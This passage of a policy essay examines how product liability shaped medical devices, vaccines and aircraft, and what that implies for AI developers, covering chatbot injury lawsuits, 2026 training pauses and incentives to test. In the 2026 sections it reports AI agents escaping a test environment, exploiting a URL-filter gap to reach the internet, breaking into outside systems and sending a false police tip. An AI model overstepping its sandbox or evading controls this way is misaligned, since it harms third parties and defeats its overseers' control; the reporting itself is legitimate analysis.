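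Galasso and Luo tested the effect on invention by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because inventors had obvious reasons to avoid those. Patenting in the two groups moved together before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. Companies of every size patented less, though the six largest patent holders were the least affected. Within the FDA's riskiest class of devices, new applications for implants fell by about half relative to those for other devices.

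Comparing American and foreign companies helps to rule out other reasons implant makers might have cut back, such as fear of being sued themselves or patients losing confidence in implants. A foreign company selling implants in the United States faced the same courts and patients, but it could more easily buy polymers from suppliers with few American assets to lose. American companies' implant patenting fell significantly more than their foreign competitors' did. In British, French and German patent records, Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in implant patents by applicants from outside the United States.

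Suppliers' patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont, because those materials had many other buyers. The lawsuits targeted DuPont, but the lost inventions would have come from small device companies that had not been accused of anything in those cases.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It lets a supplier of raw materials or components leave an implant lawsuit early if the supplier had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and the material was not defective. Implant patenting caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years later. It never rose above its earlier trend, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. By then, device makers had also found other suppliers and offered them stronger guarantees, so the Act may not explain the whole recovery.

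Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't fully subtract the injuries those devices might have caused. This is a large omission, given how Vitek's implants injured patients.

### Vaccines and light aircraft

Vaccine makers faced a milder version of DuPont's problem. A vaccine also protects people who never take it, so its maker collects only part of the benefit, as Ramakrishnan argues AI developers do, but could be liable for every injury. Several companies stopped making vaccines in the 1970s and 1980s, and Galasso and Luo cite the economist Amy Finkelstein for the view that their liability was probably out of proportion to their profits. In 1986 Congress limited manufacturers' liability and created a scheme that compensates injured children without proof of fault.

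Trials of new vaccines then increased, but the 1986 law was only one of the reasons. Finkelstein studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable and found that together they were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. Besides the 1986 law, the policies were a 1991 recommendation that all American infants receive hepatitis B vaccine and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would cover flu vaccination. Both created millions of customers. The increase therefore shows that vaccine makers respond strongly to profits, but it is only indirect evidence about lawsuits.

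Light aircraft manufacturing is the usual example of an industry that lawsuits nearly destroyed. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to an encyclopedia entry by Viscusi. Accident victims or their families sued manufacturers in 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. Liability insurance cost about $100,000 for each plane built, and Cessna stopped production. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended manufacturers' liability for planes more than 18 years old. Shipments had recovered to 2,137 by 2003, 12% of the 1978 figure.

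The collapse had other causes too. The early 1980s brought a deep recession and very high interest rates, which raised the cost of buying a plane on credit. In 1986 Congress abolished a tax credit that had made new planes cheaper for businesses. Small planes also last for decades, so new ones had to compete with thousands of used ones. The recovery after 1994 coincided with a long economic boom.

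The $100,000 figure is also misleading. Manufacturers were insuring themselves against accidents in planes they had sold years earlier, and as sales fell, they divided that cost among fewer new planes, so the collapse in sales caused some of the rise in the cost per plane. Ending production could not remove the liability for planes already flying, so that liability explains less of Cessna's decision than the figure suggests. Lawsuits probably did real damage to the industry, but the shipment figures don't show how much.

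### What carries over to AI

How companies in these industries responded depended less on the size of the liability than on how it compared with their profits from the risky product. Device makers earned enough from hip joints to stay in the market, and they put more of their research into safety. DuPont left because it earned too little to justify the liability. Separately, device makers delayed new designs until the lawsuits they were fighting were over.

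Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where large suppliers could withdraw as DuPont did. They expect withdrawals where a few rich companies supply an essential input to many industries, the customers are often small enough to go bankrupt after an accident, and these suppliers can't easily judge or insure each customer's risk. Much of this description fits frontier AI developers, which sell access to their models to thousands of smaller companies.

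Suppose the landlord in the imagined case had bought the heating controls from a start-up, which paid the developer $300 a year to run the model in that building. After the accident the start-up goes bankrupt, and its insurer points to the new exclusion for generative AI, so the tenant's lawyers turn to the developer. If the developer expects even a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $5 million injury in each building, its expected cost is $500 a year per building, which is more than the $300 it receives. It then has a good reason to stop selling to all heating companies, including the careful ones. The developer would probably go on training larger models at the same speed, just as DuPont's research continued when it left the implant market, though some people who want AI to slow down would count the developer's withdrawal as a success. The main effect would be that people build fewer useful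 products with the models.

The comparison between DuPont and AI developers is imperfect. DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic and knew little about jaws, whereas a developer trains the model whose behaviour causes the accident and often knows a good deal about how it fails. The 1998 exemption might not cover the developer, because it excludes suppliers whose own material was defective. DuPont also lost little by leaving the implant market, but a developer that stopped serving medicine, law and finance would lose some of its most valuable customers. A start-up that loses access to one model can often switch to another, or to one it can download and run itself, although switching can take years when every supplier fears being sued, as happened in the early 1990s.

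*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses a version of the supplier problem to argue against relying on lawsuits. It points out that one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third install it, so nobody can predict which of them a court will blame. The institute expects this uncertainty to produce defensive design and to favour large companies with many lawyers. The implant case supports the point about uncertainty, since DuPont won every trial and left the market anyway. The article's small-aircraft example is less convincing, for the reasons above. The argument also supports rules on who pays as much as it supports fewer lawsuits, since Congress protected suppliers in 1998 but left device makers liable, and invention recovered.

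It is harder to say whether AI developers would delay releases during litigation as device makers did. A device company could limit the disruption to one of 2,089 product types, while a frontier developer puts most of its work into a few general-purpose models. A suit about one kind of behaviour could therefore hold up a whole release, or the developer could switch that behaviour off. A seven-year delay is implausible in either case, because competitors would take the customers and an AI developer loses far more from each month of delay than a hip implant maker does.

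The fear that a fix will become evidence could affect AI developers more often, because they revise their models frequently. If the developer in the example blocked access to alarms the week after the accident, the tenant's lawyers would ask why it hadn't done so before release. But a developer has a stronger reason to make the fix anyway. An implant stays in the patient, so a better design helps only future patients, whereas a developer can replace a model on its own servers for every customer at once. Every week it leaves the old version running could bring more injuries and claims.

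Every company in the device studies had a regulator. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for product liability is weakest where regulation and market pressure are strong, because lawsuits then add little safety and legal expenses exceed a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. AI models go through nothing like the FDA's review of a pacemaker, so lawsuits have more room to improve their safety than they had with devices. The risk of losing suppliers is probably greater for AI too, because Galasso and Luo expect that problem mainly in young or lightly regulated industries, where it is not yet settled what a careful company should do.

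## Have lawsuits slowed AI releases?

Families began suing AI developers over chatbot conversations in October 2024, so there are now two years to compare with the record of device makers. A lawsuit could slow a feature of a product already on sale, the release of a finished model, or the training of the next one. Lawsuits have probably sped up restrictions on what teenagers can do with chatbots. There is little evidence that they have delayed a model. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 but gave other reasons.

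### The chatbot injury cases

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case on 22 October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Sewell had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI, an app from the start-up Character Technologies. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. No jury or appeal court considered the case, because the companies settled in January 2026, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. Conway's ruling is therefore encouraging for later plaintiffs, but it doesn't bind other judges.

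Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch it before a rival Google product. OpenAI answered in November that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

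Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California on 6 November 2025. Later plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for delusions that ended in a murder-suicide, and alleged that Google's Gemini encouraged a man to plan a mass-casualty attack before he took his own life. Google told Axios that Gemini had referred the man to a crisis hotline several times.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. By then OpenAI faced more than 20 suits (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida accuses the company of negligence, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Eight states sued OpenAI in October (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze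 Frontier AI*).

### What changed in the products

The table sets the main product changes beside a suit that the same company was already facing.

| Change | Earlier suit | Days between | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and a link to a suicide helpline, 22 October 2024 | Garcia, 22 October 2024 | 0 | Press coverage of Sewell's death |
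| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls, 12 December 2024 | Two Texas families, 9 December 2024 | 3 | Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
| ChatGPT gains parental controls, 29 September 2025 | Raine, 26 August 2025 | 34 | Federal Trade Commission inquiry and Senate hearing |
| Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s, 29 October 2025 | Three more families, mid-September 2025 | About 43 | New California law on companion chatbots; Senate bill to ban them for minors |
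| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | Seven suits, 6 November 2025 | 99 | Few remaining users |

The short gap between Garcia's lawsuit and Character.AI's October 2024 safety changes is weak evidence that the suit caused them. Safety features take more than a day to build, so the company must have started work before Garcia sued. The suit and the publicity around it may have determined when the company announced the changes.

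The parental controls in ChatGPT are the best evidence that a lawsuit changed a product. In their wrongful-death suit, the Raines asked the court to order such controls. OpenAI said the day they sued that it was planning them, and released them five weeks later. But the day before the Raines filed, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about harm to children. Meta, which faced no similar suit, also restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers that August, after Reuters published the company's lax internal rules. Pressure from journalists and officials was evidently enough to produce similar changes without a wrongful-death suit.

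When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, the most drastic change in the table, it cited news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the families suing it. The suits may have mattered more than that explanation suggests, because they helped create both kinds of pressure. A complaint can quote a dead child's conversations with a chatbot at length, which gives reporters and legislators material they couldn't otherwise get. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025. It therefore makes little sense to treat lawsuits, press coverage and legislation as separate causes. In these cases the suits seem to have worked mainly through publicity, long before any judge could have awarded damages.

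GPT-4o's retirement is weaker evidence that lawsuits affect AI releases than the model's critics and admirers tend to assume. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, nineteen days before the Raines sued, because GPT-5 had replaced it. The company restored it for paying users within days after they complained. When OpenAI retired it again in 2026, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Plaintiffs blamed the model's flattering manner for deepening users' distress, and their lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to bring it back a second time.

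OpenAI has also clearly delayed one feature. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, but OpenAI then moved the date into 2026 while it improved its system for estimating users' ages. The company didn't attribute the delay to lawsuits, though it faced several suits involving teenagers and would have had good reason to worry about giving them access by mistake.

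Device makers held back new designs during litigation, partly because they feared an improvement would count against the old product. Chatbot companies, which can update a service for every user at once, mostly changed their products within weeks. These changes restricted existing products, making chatbots safer for minors without postponing any model.

### The size of the bill

The largest known payment by an AI developer came from a copyright case. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The payment exceeded the company's revenue for that quarter, $1.4 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, according to its November securities filing as reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026).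 At that rate, $1.5 billion is about eight days' revenue.

The settlement did not noticeably slow Anthropic, even though it was large relative to sales. The company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days after the judge gave preliminary approval, and two more models by the end of November 2025. It had just raised $13 billion from investors, and it could pay the authors in instalments. The terms required it to destroy the pirated files but did not affect its models. The payment was for something Anthropic had already done, so delaying the next model would not have reduced it.

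Injury suits are different, because a better-tested chatbot should hurt fewer people and so bring fewer claims. But the amounts at stake so far look small. If OpenAI settled 20 suits for $50 million each, a hypothetical and generous figure, it would pay $1 billion, less than Anthropic paid the authors. Avoiding that expense could justify a good deal of work on how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager, but it would not justify delaying a new flagship model for months.

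### Delayed models and paused training in 2026

The injury suits had no obvious effect on OpenAI's release dates. The company released GPT-5.1 six days after the seven suits of November 2025 and GPT-5.2 a month later. It might have released them sooner without the suits, but nothing in the public record suggests this.

OpenAI did slow down in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for what to do as its models grow more dangerous, required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

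On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The halt covered the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy, and the company used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards.

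OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background Astra's possible rating and a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face. Company representatives were less direct with reporters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The pause was OpenAI's first over safety, and Fortune notes that the framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached the critical threshold.

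The delay to Astra was short, since the model was on the market by 11 September. The rest of the industry did not stop either. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

A different failure caused the September pause. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. It found a gap in the filter that controls which web addresses a system can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe to run, OpenAI had assumed this could not happen. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models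 until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its defences again. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

During the pause OpenAI also delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about it. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Supporters of liability hope for this kind of delay, in which a company finds a danger and waits. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December.

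OpenAI gave technical reasons for all of this, and the dates support them. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, says the company paused training after Florida's filing. Florida had sued in June, but it did not ask a court to restrict new models until Monday 28 September. OpenAI had announced the second pause on Friday 25 September, five days after the agent reached the internet. The company had also faced injury suits for almost a year before the Hugging Face incident without pausing any training.

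OpenAI has more than 20 suits pending and is unlikely to say that fear of lawsuits drove a safety decision, so its silence is weak evidence that legal risk played no part. After the Hugging Face incident, it could hardly have argued that a second escape was unforeseeable, and its lawyers would have known that a jury might punish it for continuing without changes. A California statute in force since January 2026 may also have made the August pause harder to avoid. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Such a fine is far less than the cost of pausing training, but a public finding that OpenAI had broken its own rules would have hurt it more than the fine.

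Pressures other than lawsuits are at least as plausible an explanation for the pauses. Before the September pause, former researchers had issued public warnings, employees had resigned, and Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*). The White House opposed a slowdown, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The companies' accord with the White House on 29 September came after the pause had begun, and it has no sanctions. The simplest explanation is that the incidents caused the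 pauses, and that the risk of punishment from any source for a worse incident gave OpenAI more reason to act.

### Asking a court to stop development

Florida's motion of 28 September asks for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would also keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. The state relies on Altman's calls for a slowdown. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," it wrote of OpenAI and Altman in the motion. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November.

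On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their lawyers. The groups want an order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the complaint. A second order would prevent AI systems from directing or carrying out research into more capable systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

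Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* first describes the Hugging Face break-in, which it says OpenAI did not discover until days later. It then describes an attempt to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It also cites the executives' own warnings of catastrophe and Anthropic's statement to investors about the limits of insurance.

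The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under it, so they are seeking a court order, which a judge would decide on without a jury. They object to five practices: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also claim this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares.

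The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which private plaintiffs have had to do to sue under this law since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could meet that test because it had diverted staff time to fighting an insurer's policy. That ruling is probably why the plaintiffs allege that Irreplaceable shifted resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

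The next difficulty is finding a law the companies have broken. Anti-hacking statutes are an obvious choice for the break-ins, but they generally require someone to have acted knowingly, and the companies will say nobody told the agents to break in. No statute forbids building a more capable model, so the case against doing so has to rest on vaguer claims of unfairness and nuisance.

Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to grant the order. A new model can be better at programming and worse at translation, and the court would have to decide, perhaps several times a month, whether that makes it "more capable". California judges may also decline an unfair competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy, as freezing five of the country's largest AI developers clearly would. Florida's request is more modest, since OpenAI could satisfy it by accepting outside checks.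 The state also doesn't need to show that it has lost money.

No court had ruled on the nonprofits' case by 13 November, and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny. A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days to answer after receiving the papers, so the first replies were not due before mid-December.

### Suing before the disaster

Lawyers doubt that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. Courts mainly deal with injuries that have occurred or are about to. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. An appeals court rejected the case in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. The injury requirement comes from the federal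 Constitution and doesn't bind state courts, which is one good reason for the nonprofits to sue in San Francisco.

They also have better evidence than the collider's opponents. Physicists had published a detailed argument that the collider was safe, whereas the heads of the AI companies have said their technology might be catastrophic, and the companies' agents have already broken into other people's systems. But a false tip to the police is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the plaintiffs will need to persuade a judge that one makes the other likely.

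One earlier campaign did delay a new technology before it hurt anyone. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked a University of California field trial of bacteria genetically modified to protect crops from frost. An appeals court upheld that part of the order, and the first trials of the bacteria took place in April 1987, though regulators and local opposition also contributed to the delay. The campaigners won without having to prove that the bacteria were dangerous, because the government agency that approved the experiment had not first properly assessed its environmental effects, as federal law required.

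No such federal duty applies to a private company that trains an AI model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of Florida's motion, suggests something similar for the company itself, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If a legislature made that a legal duty and gave outsiders the right to enforce it, a plaintiff could ask a court to halt a run because the documents were missing or inadequate, which would be far easier to prove than that a catastrophe was coming.

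Lawsuits can also discourage companies from slowing down. A separate case alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report that Bot Mutiny cites. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint pause of the kind Altman discussed in September could look like such an agreement. A developer that pauses alone avoids that risk but may lose customers to rivals that don't pause.

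## Why a company may prefer not to know

The formula for the best release date treated L, the share of the harm that a company expects to pay for, as fixed. In practice L depends partly on what the company knows. An injured person has a much stronger case if the maker tested the product, found the defect and sold it anyway. A company that foresees this may skip the test, and outsiders may never find out.

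### A test the company would refuse for free

As an invented example, suppose a new product has a 10% chance of containing a defect that would cause $1 billion of harm. A test that always finds the defect costs $5 million, and a fix that removes all the harm costs $300 million. If the company sells the product untested and the defect causes harm, it has to pay only 20% of the time, because victims struggle to prove carelessness. If it tests the product, finds the defect and sells it anyway, it always has to pay.

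Skipping the test costs the company $20 million on average (10% of $1 billion, times 20%). Testing and fixing any defect costs $35 million on average (the $5 million test plus a 10% chance of the $300 million fix). The company therefore skips the test, even though spending the $35 million would spare the public $100 million of expected harm. The table shows how the company's expected costs change under other rules.

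| Expected cost to the company, $ million | Untested seller pays 20% of the time | Untested seller pays 50% of the time | Strict liability, paid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Test, and fix any defect | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Test, and sell a defective product anyway | 105 | 105 | 105 |

Selling after a bad test result is the most expensive option under every rule, even before punitive damages, so a company that finds the defect will fix it. Under the 20% rule, an undiscovered defect costs the company $200 million on average and a discovered one costs $300 million, so the company would refuse even a free test.

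Free information normally can't hurt anyone, because people can ignore it, but the company can't ignore a bad test result that victims' lawyers can obtain in discovery. Suppose a new rule kept test results from plaintiffs, so that the company paid damages 20% of the time whatever it knew. It would then have no reason to refuse a free test, and might run one to help design its next product. But it would still sell the defective product, because the expected damages of $200 million are less than the $300 million cost of fixing it.

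The company starts testing once a seller that skipped the test would have to pay more than 35% of the time. The test itself accounts for only five of those percentage points ($5 million out of $100 million of expected harm), and the fix accounts for the other thirty ($300 million out of $1 billion). Cheaper tests would therefore change little, which matters for AI because running more simulated trials can cost far less than responding to what they reveal. If the only remedy were a three-month delay in releasing a model, at $200 million a month, the threshold would rise to 65%. The threshold also rises when the danger is rarer. With a 1% chance of a defect and the original $300 million fix, it would be 80%.

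### How liability rules change the choice

Strict liability removes the advantage of ignorance, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an activity causes expected harm of 15 without precautions, 10 if the injurer spends 3 on them, and 8 if the injurer spends 6. The total cost of harm and precautions is lowest, at 13, when the injurer spends 3. A strictly liable injurer bears that whole total, so the cheapest choice for the injurer is also the cheapest for society. The same reasoning applies to safety tests, which are also precautions.

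*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) extended the analysis to injurers who don't yet know how dangerous their activity is. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), Shavell showed that strict liability leads these injurers to learn as much about the risk as society would want. Under negligence, the result depends on whether courts consider only how carefully the injurer acted, or also whether it should have found out more. In the worked example, if courts treated skipping the test as careless, the company's chance of paying could rise from 20% to 50%, and it would test.

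A negligence rule can also encourage too much investigation. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 article that injurers who meet the legal standard are not liable even for harm that happens despite their care. They may therefore spend more on learning how to meet the standard than the information is worth to society.

The judgment-proof problem applies to testing too, so a company worth less than $350 million would skip the test even under strict liability. Strict liability also encourages testing only if the award reflects the harm that the particular product did. Kaplow and Shavell (1996) make this point in general terms in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*. If every maker paid the industry average, a company would gain nothing by learning whether its own product was one of the dangerous ones.

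Insurance can bring back the preference for ignorance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model risk-averse people who don't know whether any accident they cause will be minor or severe. In the model, finding out is free, courts make no mistakes, and insurers charge exactly the expected cost of claims. People who don't find out can buy cover at a premium based on the average risk. People who do may learn that they must spend much more on premiums and precautions, and they can't insure against that discovery. Knowledge still helps them choose the right precautions, but the risk of bad news can outweigh this benefit under both strict liability and negligence. The effect is probably weaker for a large company whose shareholders hold many other investments, and an insurer can prevent it by refusing to cover untested products.

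### When only the maker can find out

The 20% in the example is most realistic where victims need evidence that only the company could produce. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, made this argument about chemical makers in 1997. A person who develops cancer after years of exposure to a solvent has to prove that the solvent can cause cancer. That takes long, expensive studies, and usually only the manufacturer has the money and opportunity to do them before people fall ill. A manufacturer that does no studies saves money and leaves future plaintiffs without evidence. Wagner proposed easing victims' burden of proof when a manufacturer had not done basic testing, which in the example means raising the 20%.

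The Environmental Protection Agency found in 1998 that 43% of the roughly 3,000 chemicals Americans used in the largest quantities had no basic toxicity data available to the public, and only 7% had a full set. This fits Wagner's argument but doesn't prove it. Federal law didn't require most of those tests, so companies may have skipped them to save money, and some may have had results they never published.

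Frontier AI developers have a similar advantage over people their models injure, since outsiders can't test a model until its developer gives them access. The advantage shrinks after release, when researchers and plaintiffs' experts can run their own tests on most models.

### Requiring companies to publish

A rule that makes companies publish whatever they find can reduce testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that each sell a different product and can pay to learn how harmful it is. Buyers know how dangerous such products are on average but can't tell whether a silent company has tested. The model first assumes that injured buyers get no compensation, so bad news hurts a company only by reducing its sales.

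An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose 100,000 people might buy a product that costs nothing to make, and the most they would pay for a harmless version is spread evenly between zero and $100. The product does either $20 or $60 of harm to every buyer, with equal odds. Buyers who expect the average of $40 will pay $40 less for it. The company does best by charging $30, which brings in 30,000 buyers and $900,000. If it has to publish its test result, it earns $1.6 million when the test shows $20 of harm and $400,000 when it shows $60. The average is $1 million, so the test is worth $100,000 to the company.

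Now suppose companies may keep their test results private, and 40 out of 100 test their products. Twenty get good results and publish them. The other 20 say nothing, like the 60 companies that never tested. Buyers estimate that a silent company's product causes $45 of harm on average, and a silent company earns about $756,000. A company that tests has an even chance of earning $1.6 million or $756,000, so testing raises its expected earnings by about $422,000 before the cost of the test. If the test costs $150,000, the company will run it only if it may hide a bad result.

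Polinsky and Shavell prove that with demand of this kind, a test is worth twice as much to society as to a company that must publish. Here the test is worth $200,000 to society, so society loses when the company skips a $150,000 test. But under voluntary disclosure, 20 companies sell products that do $60 of harm to buyers who expect $45. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple way to tell in advance which will be.

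Companies with bad test results can hide them by staying silent because some other companies haven't tested, and buyers can't tell the two apart. If buyers knew that every company had tested, the safest of the silent companies would publish its results to set itself apart, then the next safest, until silence amounted to an admission of bad results.

Liability changes these results less than one might expect. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, every company takes proper care and pays no damages, so the trade-off between testing and disclosure remains. Under strict liability, buyers know they will receive full compensation and stop worrying about the risk, so the disclosure rule makes no difference. If buyers can also protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug with food, a strictly liable company has a reason to publish even bad news, because it pays less in damages when buyers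 are careful.

These conclusions depend on courts compensating everyone who deserves it and on test results never becoming evidence in a negligence case. The model also leaves out bystanders like the tenant, who buys nothing and so can't punish a silent company by shopping elsewhere. Its most useful lesson for AI is that mandatory disclosure does harm only by reducing testing. Polinsky and Shavell point out that requiring companies to publish would clearly be better if a regulator could perfectly control how much they test.

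Companies can also hide bad news after someone sues. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, economists at Vanderbilt University, modelled confidential settlements in 2005. In their model, a company that settles each claim in secret keeps later buyers from learning how often its product fails. It then has less reason to make the product safe, so its products are on average more dangerous than those of a company committed to openness. Buyers who suspect this buy less. If an outside auditor can check a company's openness cheaply enough, the company may give up secrecy to win those buyers back.

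### The duty to warn

The duty to warn gives companies a reason to test and to tell people what they find. A manufacturer must warn users about dangers that aren't obvious, and not knowing about a danger is only a limited excuse. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Courts in most states do excuse a company for a danger that nobody could have discovered at the time.

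A company has more reason to test when it can respond to a bad result with a warning, which often costs far less than a fix. Suppose the defect in the worked example has no practical fix, but users who know about it can mostly avoid the harm. Warning them costs $80 million in lost sales, and the company owes nothing to people it has properly warned. Testing, and warning if necessary, now costs $13 million on average, less than the $20 million cost of staying ignorant, so the company tests. It couldn't rely on a warning if the original $300 million fix were available, because courts generally don't accept a warning in place of a reasonable fix.

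The duty also produces too many warnings. An extra line on a label costs the company almost nothing, while leaving it out could lose a lawsuit, and courts seldom punish a company for a label that is too long. Judge Stephen Williams wrote in *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988) that the main burden of a warning is the effort it takes users to read and absorb it. A 2011 study of more than 5,000 American drug labels found an average of 70 side effects per drug, so many that a patient is unlikely to notice the most important ones.

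A broad warning is even easier to write for AI, because a developer could tell every customer that its model may make mistakes or take unintended actions, which is true of every model on the market. The landlord in the imagined case would have learned much more from a sentence saying that the model had disabled a monitoring system in 3 of 200 trials. Only a developer that had run the trials could write that sentence, and the landlord's lawyers would later quote it in court to show what the developer knew. Whether the duty to warn encourages candour therefore depends on whether courts reject vague warnings, since a developer that can rely on one can protect itself without testing anything.

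Lawyers disagree about whether companies should also pay for harm from dangers that nobody could have known about until people were hurt. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that strict liability for such harm distorts testing. A company may test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. It may also test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. That fear seems realistic at AI companies, where former researchers have gone public with their concerns.

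Similar problems arise when a company receives reports of injuries from a product already on sale and must decide whether to recall it. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that existing law gives manufacturers bad incentives for making that decision.

### Injury reports that the public could not see

Most of the arguments so far rest on theoretical models, but Galasso and Luo used an obscure FDA programme to measure one of the links, between public information about injuries and the chance of a lawsuit.

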